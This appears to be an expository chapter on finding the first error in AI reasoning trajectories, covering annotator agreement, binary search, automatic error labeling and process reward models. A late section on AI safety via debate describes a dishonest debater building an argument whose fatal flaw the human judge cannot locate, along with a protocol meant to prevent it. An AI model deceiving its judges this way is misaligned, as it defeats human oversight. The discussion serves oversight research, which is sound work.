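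Raw agreement can look high when there are few possible answers. Two people who accept or reject proofs by tossing a coin will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between two annotators and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the accept-or-reject decisions of Fang and colleagues, it was 0.771. With 89.4% observed agreement, that corresponds to about 54% expected by chance.

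*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports nearly the same kappa, 0.78, for a different judgement. Two annotators with three years of software development experience independently marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed runs by coding agents. The runs averaged about 50 steps, so two people choosing steps at random would rarely agree. If the calculation treated every step number as a separate label, a kappa of 0.78 means that the annotators chose the same step in roughly 79% of runs, compared with 89% raw agreement for a similar kappa on a two-way choice.

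Wang and colleagues selected their runs for clarity, so their kappa doesn't show that errors are easier to locate in code than in proofs. They started with 500 candidates and removed those with ambiguous task descriptions, then those whose tests checked requirements that the task didn't mention. Of the 364 that remained, they kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might have pointed to separate mistakes.

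Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha can weight disagreements by size, so that marks at steps 12 and 13 count as closer than marks at steps 12 and 60, or it can treat all disagreements the same. Chen and colleagues don't state which version they used.

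Three annotators labelled 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on which part of the system was responsible and 0.64 on which step. It is unclear how many runs these values cover, because agreement can only be calculated for runs that at least two people labelled. According to the paper, the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves in the first round.

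The annotators were also looking for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which can come after the first error. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it two steps later. The annotators would mark the fact-checker's step, because the run could still have recovered before then. Someone marking the first false statement would choose the invention.

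Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs in Who&When, whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and context they received. They judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the log. So some of the uncertainty that Who&When's annotators reported may come from incomplete logs, and more careful reading wouldn't remove it.

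The studies can't be ranked by how well their experts agreed, because a kappa for two people, an alpha for three and the share of cases where three people agree are on different scales. Even on a common scale, a study that drops unclear cases would show higher agreement than one that seeks them out. A team choosing an instruction sheet would learn more by having two of its own experts mark the same sample of trajectories and checking how far apart their marks are.

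### Resuming a run from the corrected step

Two people can agree on a step and both be wrong about its role in the failure. A more direct test for decisive errors is to correct the marked step and see whether the run then succeeds. Wang and colleagues did this for 30 randomly chosen runs from their set of coding failures.

The annotators wrote a corrected version of the marked step without looking at the reference solution. The correction could be a better diagnosis or plan, or a repaired piece of code. It replaced the marked step, and everything before that step stayed the same. The agent then continued from that point under the original settings. All 30 runs succeeded.

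With 30 successes in 30 attempts, the true success rate is probably above 90%. The result supports the claim that the marked step was on a path that led to the failure. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the step was the only cause.

Two comparisons would have made the test stronger. The first is to rerun the agent from the marked step without a correction, because an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt, and some of the runs might have recovered this way. The second is to correct a later step instead, such as one five places after the marked step. A human correction can give the agent a large part of the solution, so if the later correction had rescued just as many runs, the test would be weak evidence about the error's exact location. The test also can't show whether the marked step was the *earliest* decisive error, because the annotators didn't correct any earlier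 steps.

### When an expert misses the first error

An expert who overlooks the first error usually still finds something wrong later on, and the resulting mark can look well founded. ProcessBench contains a short example. The problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. An AI model answers in five steps:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
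3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore *n* = 28.

The right answer is 152. The formula in step 3 is false, because cos(180° − θ) has the opposite sign to cos θ. But it looks like a true one, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so a hurried expert might miss the error. Step 4 is correct. At step 5, the expert sees that 28 doesn't match the reference answer and marks that step as the first error. The expert has good evidence that step 5 is wrong and may feel quite certain, but the mark implies that the false formula in step 3 is correct.

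Groups of experts miss errors too. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that their experts had judged error-free but whose final answer didn't match the reference. These made up less than 1% of cases, mostly Olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference was wrong, several experts had overlooked an error even though they could see the correct answer. The true rate of missed errors is probably higher, because this check can't detect errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

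A simple calculation shows how misses add up over a long trajectory. Suppose again that each step is wrong with probability *q* = 0.02, and that the expert notices each error with probability *d* = 0.8 and never objects to a correct step. If the expert passes a step without comment, the probability that it really is correct is (1 − *q*) / (1 − *qd*), or about 99.6%. A mark at step *k* is in the right place only if all *k* − 1 steps before it are correct, which has probability

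((1 − *q*) / (1 − *qd*))ᵏ⁻¹.

A mark at step 10 is right 96% of the time, compared with 82% at step 50 and 67% at step 100. When an expert reads all 100 steps and reports no error, the trajectory is error-free in about two thirds of cases. Late marks label the most steps as correct, so they are the most likely to label a faulty step as correct.

Experts can also object to correct steps. If this expert wrongly rejects one correct step in a hundred, about 38% of the marks will fall on correct steps, because correct steps are far more common than errors. A false alarm does less harm than a miss to the labels on earlier steps, because the expert doesn't approve any additional faulty steps. But the expert stops reading there, so the real error further on goes unrecorded.

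A second independent reader catches some of the errors the first one misses. If each reader notices 80% of errors, together they will notice 96%. But always taking the earlier of their two marks would also combine their false alarms, so about half of the final marks would fall on correct steps. The readers can avoid much of this by discussing their differences, as the annotators of Who&When did. Such checking takes a good deal of expert time. In Hard2Verify, review took up about two fifths of the average time spent on each solution.

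## Finding the error by binary search

A reviewer who reads from the top spends most of the time on correct steps. Binary search lets the reviewer skip many of them, because each check rules out about half of the remaining steps. Programmers use the same method to find which change to a program introduced a bug.

### Six questions for 64 steps

In each *probe*, the reviewer judges whether everything up to a given step is correct. Between probes, the reviewer keeps two numbers. *Low* is the last step they have cleared, and *high* is a step by which they have judged that an error has occurred.

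1. Set *low* to 0 and *high* to the number of the last step.
2. If *high* is exactly one more than *low*, stop and mark step *high* as the first error.
3. Otherwise, let *mid* be the number halfway between *low* and *high*, rounded down.
4. Ask whether everything up to step *mid* is correct.
5. If the answer is yes, set *low* to *mid*. If it is no, set *high* to *mid*. Go back to line 2.

Suppose a failed trajectory has 64 steps and the first error is at step 41.

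| Probe | Steps in question | Answer | Where the first error can still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | correct | 33–64 |
| 2 | 1–48 | contains an error | 33–48 |
| 3 | 1–40 | correct | 41–48 |
| 4 | 1–44 | contains an error | 41–44 |
| 5 | 1–42 | contains an error | 41–42 |
| 6 | 1–41 | contains an error | 41 |

In a 64-step trajectory, six accurate answers isolate the first error. A trajectory of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* probes, rounded up, which is 8 for 200 steps and 10 for 1,000. This works only if the trajectory contains an error. If it doesn't, every answer would be "correct", and the reviewer would mark step 64 without having looked at it. When the trajectory might be error-free, the reviewer needs one more probe that covers all the steps.

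Binary search depends on every answer being right and on the answers being monotone, meaning they switch only once, from "correct" to "contains an error". The answers can switch back if the expert judges only whether the current state is correct, because agents repair some of their mistakes.

Without monotonicity, the search still ends at a step where a good state turned bad, since *low* always marks a good state and *high* a bad one. But it may not be the earliest such step, because the result depends on where the probes fall. Say an agent breaks a file at step 10, repairs it at step 20 and breaks it again at step 41. The reviewer probes step 32 and finds the file in order, so the search ends at step 41. If the repair had come at step 35 instead, the reviewer would have found the file broken at step 32, and the search would have ended at step 10.

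### What a probe costs the expert

Six probes sound much cheaper than 41 steps of reading, but that depends on what the expert has to do to answer one.

In a 64-line proof with its first error in line 41, the reviewer has to read lines 1 to 32 to answer the probe at line 32. For the probe at line 48, they read on from line 33 and find the error at line 41, which makes the other four probes unnecessary. A reviewer who simply read from the top would have read the same 41 lines, so the search saved no reading. No other choice of probes would have helped. Marking line 41 as the first error implies that lines 1 to 40 are correct, and if reading is the only way to check a line, somebody has to read all forty.

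Binary search saves time when an expert can check a stretch of steps without reading them. Suppose an agent reorganises a hospital pharmacy's stock database in 64 steps, and its software saves a copy of the database after each one. At the end, a pharmacist notices that the database gives the wrong strength for one drug. She looks the drug up in the copy from step 32, where the strength is right, and then in the copy from step 48, where it is wrong. She keeps halving the range until she finds that the error first appears at step 41. At two minutes each, the six lookups take 12 minutes, and reading step 41 takes perhaps three more. Reading from the first step at three minutes per step would have taken about two hours. These times are invented, but other plausible times would give a similar result.

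She has found the step that spoiled this one record, but step 12 may have deleted a different drug, and none of her lookups would have shown it. If a program can do the lookup, it can usually check all 64 copies, so binary search is unnecessary. Binary search helps most when a person has to judge each state but doesn't need to know how it came about, as when an architect looks through saved versions of a floor plan to see when a fire exit disappeared.

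In mathematics, a known intermediate result can be used like a saved state. If the reference solution gives an area of 12 halfway through and the model's proof also has 12 at line 32, the error that made the final answer wrong is probably after that line. A matching result is weaker evidence than a check of the lines themselves. Zheng and colleagues' experts often found wrong steps in Olympiad-level solutions that had correct final answers, and there is no reason to trust a correct intermediate result more than a correct final answer.

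None of the studies discussed here had human experts locate errors by binary search, so they don't show how much time it would save. A trial would have to measure the time each probe takes, including the extra time experts need to get oriented after jumping to a new step. Someone who opens a run at step 48 has to work out what the agent was trying to do there, which someone who had just read step 47 would already know.

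### When some answers are wrong

Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A single wrong answer makes the final result wrong, because the reviewer never returns to a discarded half.

A single wrong answer makes the search end at the step probed or the one after it. If the reviewer wrongly reports an error by step 32 in the example, the search moves to steps 1 to 32. These are all correct, so every later answer is "correct", and the search ends at step 32. If the reviewer wrongly clears steps 1 to 48, every later answer is "contains an error", and the search ends at step 49. Repeating the two probes on either side of the final mark is a quick way to catch the mistake.

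The reviewer can also put each probe to three people and go with the majority. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three are, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. This requires 18 answers, and all six majorities are right with probability 0.972⁶, or about 84%. Asking the third person only when the first two disagree gives the same result with about 13 answers on average. A better rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by two, which takes between 14 and 15 answers on average and gives the right final mark 93% of the time.

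The mathematics of this problem is much older than language models. In *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) studied how to estimate the position of an unknown point between 0 and 1. An observer chooses where to measure, and the probability of each result depends on whether the point lies to the left or right of the measurement. Probing a trajectory is this kind of measurement, with the first error as the unknown point.

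Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, allow the error rate to vary from place to place. They picture a row of coins whose chance of heads rises from one end to the other, and the task is to find where that chance passes one half. In one of their examples, a new tennis player has to be ranked among *n* others by playing matches. The new player will occasionally beat someone better, and the results are least informative when the opponent is about equally good. Reviewing may well be similar, because an expert asked about step 60 can see what the error at step 41 led to, while at step 41 the error may still look harmless.

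Karp and Kleinberg explain why taking a vote at every probe is wasteful in a long search. As the number of probes grows, each has to be more reliable and so needs more votes. They give two algorithms that avoid this growth in votes per probe. One backtracks when later answers suggest a wrong turn. The other gives every position a weight, roughly the degree of belief that the switch is there, and adjusts all the weights after each answer instead of discarding half the positions.

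Suppose 64 steps start with equal weights and answers are right 90% of the time. If the first answer clears steps 1 to 32, those steps keep 10% of the weight and steps 33 to 64 hold the other 90%. The next probe goes to step 46, which divides the total weight about evenly, rather than to step 48, the midpoint of steps 33 to 64. If later answers keep placing the error at the low end of the range, the weight on the first 32 steps grows until the probes return there.

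For a fixed error rate *p*, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives the number of answers that a version of Burnashev and Zigangirov's method needs on average. It is at most

(log *n* + log(1/δ) + log((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / *I*(*p*),

where *n* is the number of positions, δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result, and *I*(*p*) is the information in one answer, about 0.53 bits when *p* is 10%. For 64 steps and a 1% chance of a wrong mark, this comes to about 30 answers. Fixed majorities would need nine answers per probe, or 54 in all. But asking until one answer leads by three reaches the same reliability with about 22 on average, so for trajectories of this length the simple rule is good enough.

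All of these figures assume that repeated answers are independent, but one expert's answers to the same question aren't. The expert remembers the last answer, and even if they didn't, whatever misled them the first time would still be there. For example, someone who believes that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) will approve that line every time. Suppose that in 5% of probes the expert has a blind spot and always answers wrongly, and that random slips account for the rest of the 10% error rate. Taking the majority of three answers per probe then gives a correct mark about 70% of the time, rather than the 84% expected if answers were independent. If blind spots cause all the errors, repeating the question doesn't improve accuracy.

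Emadi gives a formula for this loss in the related case of sampling several continuations from the same point. If any two results have correlation ρ, then *W* of them are worth only

*W* / (1 + (*W* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large *W* gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ. For a language model's attempts at grade-school problems Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, so any number of attempts was worth about two. The same formula applies to averaging an expert's repeated judgements, although nobody in these studies measured the correlation for experts. A second expert with different training is likely to add more than a third answer from the first.

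Errors on *different* probes aren't independent either. The probes at steps 48, 44, 42 and 41 all depend on whether the expert notices the same mistake, so an expert who can see it will probably answer all four correctly, and one who can't will get all four wrong. The overall chance of success may then be well above 53%, but the failures will be harder to catch because the answers will be consistent.

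### Letting a model answer the probes

The working systems that use binary search to find errors in reasoning have no human reviewer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which locates errors in solutions to problems with known answers. To check a solution up to a given step, OmegaPRM gives a model the steps so far and has the model finish the solution eight times. If at least one attempt reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the steps so far as correct and searches the later steps for the error. Otherwise, it searches within the steps it just checked.

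OmegaPRM divides each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, even if this splits a sentence. Binary search then finds the faulty piece with four probes of eight continuations each, or 32 continuations in total, compared with 128 if the system probed after every piece. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations for further searching. It starts with those that went wrong from a point where the model usually succeeds, because they contain avoidable mistakes.

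Luo and colleagues report a 75-fold gain in efficiency, measured in labels rather than located errors. With the same amount of computation, they produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from probing every step. Binary search can explain only a small part of that gain, since it cuts the work about fourfold at this length. Most of the rest must come from reusing continuations.

They used the labels to train a reward model, then used its scores to weight the votes among 64 answers to each problem. On the 500 problems of MATH500, Gemini Pro got 69.4% right this way, compared with 67.6% using a reward model trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and 67.2% using a plain majority vote. The nine-problem lead over human labels doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because the human labels were for another model's solutions.

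Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, made the search adaptive. In 22,000 failed solutions, they found that the first error comes earlier when the problem is hard than when it is easy. Their system, EpicPRM, therefore first probes a solution about a quarter of the way through for a hard problem, in the middle for a moderate one and three quarters of the way through for an easy one. It also generates between 16 and 72 continuations per probe, stopping once enough of them succeed. They compared three ways of finding the first error in the same 800 faulty solutions.

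| Method | Probes | Continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step from the top | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Plain binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM's adaptive search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search generated 64% fewer tokens than checking step by step. Little of that reduction came from the choice of starting point, which saved only 81 probes over plain binary search. More came from using about 28 continuations per probe instead of about 50. Binary search itself also saved less than the 64-step example suggests, taking 3.3 probes per solution compared with 5.3 for checking step by step. The solutions averaged only ten steps, so checking from the top soon reached the error anyway.

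#### Recoverable is not the same as correct

These probes measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, which is not what a reviewer would judge, so they can place the error too early or too late.

OmegaPRM marks the error too late when the model recovers from a mistake. In the museum problem, step 6 leaves out the teachers' lunches. Suppose OmegaPRM probes after step 5 and gets a right answer, then probes after step 7. Seven of the eight continuations keep the wrong total, but one corrects the omission and reaches the right answer, $15.00. OmegaPRM therefore labels steps 1 to 7 as correct, including the error in step 6. If no continuation from step 8 succeeds, it marks step 8 as the first error, although that step correctly adds up the shops' gifts. Sun and colleagues show a similar case, in which continuations reached the right answer despite an obvious error in step 6.

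The system marks an error too early when the steps are sound but the model can't finish the problem. A weak model might succeed from steps 2, 3 and 4 of the museum solution, then fail all eight times from step 5. The system would then mark step 5 as the first error, even though its sum is correct.

More continuations make the search less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to overlook an error. If a model recovers from an error in 10% of its attempts, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and the search then overlooks the error. With 48 continuations, this happens more than 99% of the time. But if the steps are correct and the model finishes the problem in only 5% of attempts, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, while all 48 fail only about 9% of the time. When Luo and colleagues describe the search, they assume that neither mistake occurs. In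 practice, they left out problems that were too hard or too easy for the model, and they list the remaining noise as a limitation.

EpicPRM replaces the rule that one success is enough. It divides the model's success rate from the steps so far by its success rate from the question alone, and reports an error if the ratio is at most 0.5. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 10% of the time after a mistake, the ratio is 0.25, so EpicPRM catches the mistake even though the model sometimes recovers. On a hard problem where the success rate is 5% both before and after a correct step, the ratio is 1 and the step passes. But a correct first step towards an unusual proof can also halve the success rate and be marked as an error, and an error that the model nearly always repairs will still pass.

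Sun and colleagues trained the same base model once on their 50,000 automatic labels and once on Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 human ones. Each of the two reward models then picked the best of 128 answers written by each of three other models. The reward model trained on automatic labels did slightly better with two of the three and slightly worse with the third. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error that human experts marked, it scored 35.5 on average, compared with 41.1 for the one trained on human labels. It did better on grade-school problems and worse on the three harder sets. The human data set was sixteen times larger, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of label, but the results fit the idea that recoverability is a better guide to which answers are promising than to where the mistakes are.

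*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) defines its target that way from the start, calling the share of successful continuations the *quality* of a partial solution. This is close to the right quantity for a team that wants to know when a run became hard to save, but the wrong one for rewarding only sound reasoning. Every such probe also compares answers with a known solution, so it can't be used for the open-ended work where expert time is scarcest.

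### Choosing the checkpoints in advance

Binary search decides where to look next after each answer. Sometimes that isn't possible, for instance because the checks have to take place while the work is under way, or because several experts inspect different points at the same time. Emadi proves where a fixed set of inspections should go. The aim is to learn from many trajectories which steps tend to be at fault, when the trace that a step leaves in later results fades by a constant factor at each stage. The hardest step to judge is then the one furthest from the next inspection, so the best schedule keeps the longest gap as short as possible. With *m* inspections in *H* steps, even spacing achieves a longest gap of

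*H* / (*m* + 1), rounded up.

Three evenly spaced inspections of a 64-step process come after steps 16, 32 and 48. In a simulated 20-step process with three inspections, Emadi found that even spacing gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower than early, late or random schedules did.

When some steps blur the trace more than others, Emadi measures distance by signal loss rather than by number of steps. A step that preserves a fraction η of the signal counts as ln(1/η), and these amounts are added up. Placing each inspection as far along as the sample size allows uses the fewest inspections. Suppose the first 20 of 64 steps preserve 70% of the signal each, the other 44 preserve 90% each, and the sample size allows a total loss of 4.6 between inspections. The first inspection then goes after step 12 and the second after step 36, and no more are needed. With two evenly spaced inspections, after steps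 21 and 42, the loss before the first inspection would be far over the limit.

A fixed schedule is much worse than binary search at finding the error in a particular run. Six evenly spaced inspections of 64 steps leave gaps of up to ten steps, while six adaptive probes narrow the error down to a single step. Emadi also proves that the number of inspections must grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the number of trajectories needed manageable, whereas binary search needs only one more probe each time the length doubles. The two results are compatible because binary search assumes that each answer settles whether anything has gone wrong so far, while an inspection in Emadi's model shows only the current state, in which the trace of an early mistake may have faded.

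### Letting two parties narrow the disagreement

Most of the effort in a probe goes into checking everything before it. Computer scientists found a way to avoid this for calculations that a client lacks the computing power to repeat. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) describe a method in which the client gives the same calculation to several servers and is guaranteed to be able to determine the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

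When two servers run the same program on the same input but report different results, their calculations agree at the start and disagree at the end. The client asks each server for the state of its calculation at the midpoint. If the two states match, the client searches the second half next, and if they differ, it searches the first. For a calculation of a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client runs that step itself to see which server was wrong. The servers can send short fingerprints computed from their states instead of the whole states.

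At each midpoint, the client only has to check whether the servers still agree, which takes almost no work. If they do, the state must be right, because one of them is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), by the same researchers, turns the idea into a system for cloud computing. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends it from calculations to the quality of models whose workings a learner can't inspect. Two powerful provers compete, one of them honest, and this lets the learner judge the models more accurately and with fewer resources than it could alone.

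An expert who reviews AI work would like the same arrangement, in which two AI systems argue over a trajectory and the expert rules on one step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes something close to this. Two systems take opposite sides of a question, each attacks the weak points in the other's case, and a human judge decides who won. In the versions that resemble binary search, one side breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

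An honest server can always find where the other server's calculation went wrong, because two honest runs of a program produce identical states. But arguments lack this property, so an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. An example from number theory shows why narrowing the search doesn't help. Take a 600-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and neither debater can find them. The judge can check only whether one given number divides it. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because no number in the lower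 half of the possible divisors divides it, and none in the upper half does either. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, so they have to guess at this split and at every later one. After about a thousand rounds, the judge checks one candidate, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and rules for the dishonest debater.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the number example, the estimator can give each half a probability of one half. The prover can't factor the number either, so it can't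 know which estimate to attack. A debater can therefore no longer win by hiding a flaw that it couldn't find itself, and the paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The proof requires *stability*, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on small changes in the estimated probabilities. Long chains of reasoning tend not to meet this condition. If a conclusion needs 64 independent steps to hold, lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to about 53%. A 64-step proof is therefore a hard case for this protocol, even though it is a natural candidate for binary search.

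## Training a reward model on first-error labels

Experts can read only a small share of what a model writes, but their marks can train a process reward model to score the steps of solutions that no expert has seen. Studies differ in how they turn a mark into training labels and how they combine the step scores.

### Turning one mark into several labels

A process reward model gives each step *t* of a solution a score *p*(*t*), its estimated probability that the work is correct. The score for step 6 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 6. During training, a step labeled "correct" adds a penalty of −log *p*(*t*), and a step labeled "incorrect" adds −log(1 − *p*(*t*)). Confident mistakes add the largest penalties. For example, a wrong step adds 0.7 if its score is 0.5 and 4.6 if its score is 0.99.

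Suppose the expert marks step *k* in a solution with *T* steps. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether everything so far is correct, which makes step *k* and all later steps incorrect. The total penalty, or *loss*, is

−[log *p*(1) + … + log *p*(*k* − 1)] − [log(1 − *p*(*k*)) + … + log(1 − *p*(*T*))].

Lightman and colleagues train only up to the first incorrect step, so their loss has a single term for the error:

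−[log *p*(1) + … + log *p*(*k* − 1)] − log(1 − *p*(*k*)).

This leaves out a third label, "neutral", which they usually counted as correct. For a solution without errors, the two losses are the same.

In the museum solution, step 6 forgets the teachers' lunches. The table shows the penalties for a half-trained reward model with invented scores.

| Step | Score | Penalty when all later steps count as incorrect | Penalty when training stops at the error |
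|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.9 each | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 6 (lunch for 24) | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 7 (total cost) | 0.4 | 0.51 | – |
| 8 (shops' gifts) | 0.8 | 1.61 | – |
| 9 and 10 | 0.4 each | 1.02 | – |
| Total | | 3.89 | 0.75 |

Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, step 8 accounts for 41% of the penalty, even though its arithmetic (3 × $6 = $18) is correct. Its label is still right under the rule, because the steps so far contain an error. To reduce the penalty, the reward model has to keep its score low after step 6, however sensible the later steps look.

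Under Lightman and colleagues' rule, the reward model trains only on steps whose predecessors are all sound, so it never trains on steps 7 to 10. It could score step 8 high because the sum is right or low because the running total is wrong, and nothing in its training favours either score.

The rules also weight early errors differently. If the first of ten steps is wrong, Uesato and colleagues' rule labels all ten steps "incorrect", while Lightman and colleagues' rule labels only the first step "incorrect". The ten labels come from a single judgement, so they contain no more information than the one label.

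Unlike Yang and colleagues' labels, neither rule rewards a repair. If the museum solver later adds the missing lunches, Uesato and colleagues' rule still labels the remaining steps incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues' rule ignores them.

The difference matters less for locating the error. Jia, Fang and colleagues point out that scoring prefixes amounts to detecting the first error, because the first prefix with a bad score shows where it is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores in the table place the error at step 6, and the later scores don't affect this.

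Later scores do matter when a program uses them to guide a solution while the model is writing it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots the scores of several reward models on two example solutions. One model, which learned to rank steps indirectly from final outcomes, can return to high scores after a fatal error. The scores from the paper's own model dropped at the first error and stayed low. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common either pattern is.

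Some researchers still label everything from the first error onward as incorrect. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) splits solutions at full stops and semicolons, then gives a negative label to the segment containing the first mistake and to every later segment. Its problems are artificial enough for a parser to find that mistake, so nobody has to label the solutions by hand.

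### Combining step scores into one score

A program that picks the best of many solutions needs one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. They train the model only on steps up to and including the first error, so the score for step *t*, *p*(*t*), estimates the probability that the step is correct if all the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is correct. The alternative is to use the lowest step score.

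These methods can rank solutions differently. Suppose solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has four steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.70.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Solution B | 0.67 | 0.70 |

B ranks higher by the product of the step scores, and A by the minimum. Multiplying penalises length, since a hundred steps at 0.99 give a product of only 0.37. Taking the minimum doesn't account for the number of doubtful steps, so a hundred slightly doubtful steps score no worse than one.

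Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum of the step scores on 500 competition problems, with 1,860 solutions to choose from for each. When neutral steps counted as correct, ranking by the product picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and ranking by the minimum did so for 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The best and worst results are four problems apart, so the choice of method hardly mattered for these solutions. It could matter more for agent runs with 200 steps.

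Multiplying step scores doesn't suit a model trained with Uesato and colleagues' labels, because each score already estimates the probability that every step so far is correct. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct given that the earlier ones are, the ideal scores fall from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.60 at step 10, which is the probability that the whole ten-step solution is correct. Multiplying all ten scores would count the doubt about step 1 ten times and give about 0.06. Taking the minimum gives 0.60, because the ideal scores never rise from one step to the next.

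### The first comparison, on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. This definition combines two targets from the chair order, the first false statement and the first step that must be undone.

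To qualify, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. Three of the researchers had already agreed on where those mistakes were. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed. The researchers then had 20% of the training problems labelled twice and removed all the work of four annotators, about a fifth of the data, because their marks agreed with others' less than 75% of the time. They kept 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, about six per solution.

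On the solutions labelled twice, the remaining annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is slightly overstated because the researchers had used the same solutions to decide which annotators to remove. Agreement was much weaker on solutions with correct final answers. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but the kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes are often fairly obvious when the final answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right.

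Their *outcome reward model* also scores every step, but each step's label is whether the final answer was right. These labels need no annotators, so the researchers generated 96 solutions per training problem, about 680,000 in all and over 400 times as many as the annotators marked. Because there were so few marks, the researchers started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights and then trained it on the marks. The comparison is therefore between outcome training alone and outcome training followed by training on a small number of human marks.

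#### Reinforcement learning one step at a time

The process reward model then helped train the policy:

1. The policy writes 96 candidates for the next step.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score joins the solution.
3. This continues until the solution gives a final answer or reaches 15 steps.
4. The policy learns to imitate the solutions built this way, and the procedure starts again.

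The researchers ran five rounds and kept the best one. In the version based on the outcome reward model, the policy wrote 96 complete solutions and imitated the highest-scoring one. In the version based only on final answers, it imitated solutions with correct answers.

They chose the best round by its final-answer error on the test problems, which makes the results of all three versions look slightly better than they should.

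#### What the marks changed

The *final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The *reasoning error* is the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found a wrong step. For every row in the table, a reward model helped choose the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Starting policy | Reinforcement learning | Reward model that chose the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
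|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answers | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Trained on worked solutions | None | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on worked solutions | None | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Trained on worked solutions | Final answers | Outcome | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained on worked solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
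| Trained on worked solutions | Process reward model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer error was similar under process and outcome supervision, but reasoning error differed more. It was 3.8% with process feedback and 12.4% in what Uesato and colleagues call the best result for training directly on final answers. Using an outcome reward model instead of final answers cut reasoning error to 5.5%, closing most of the gap.

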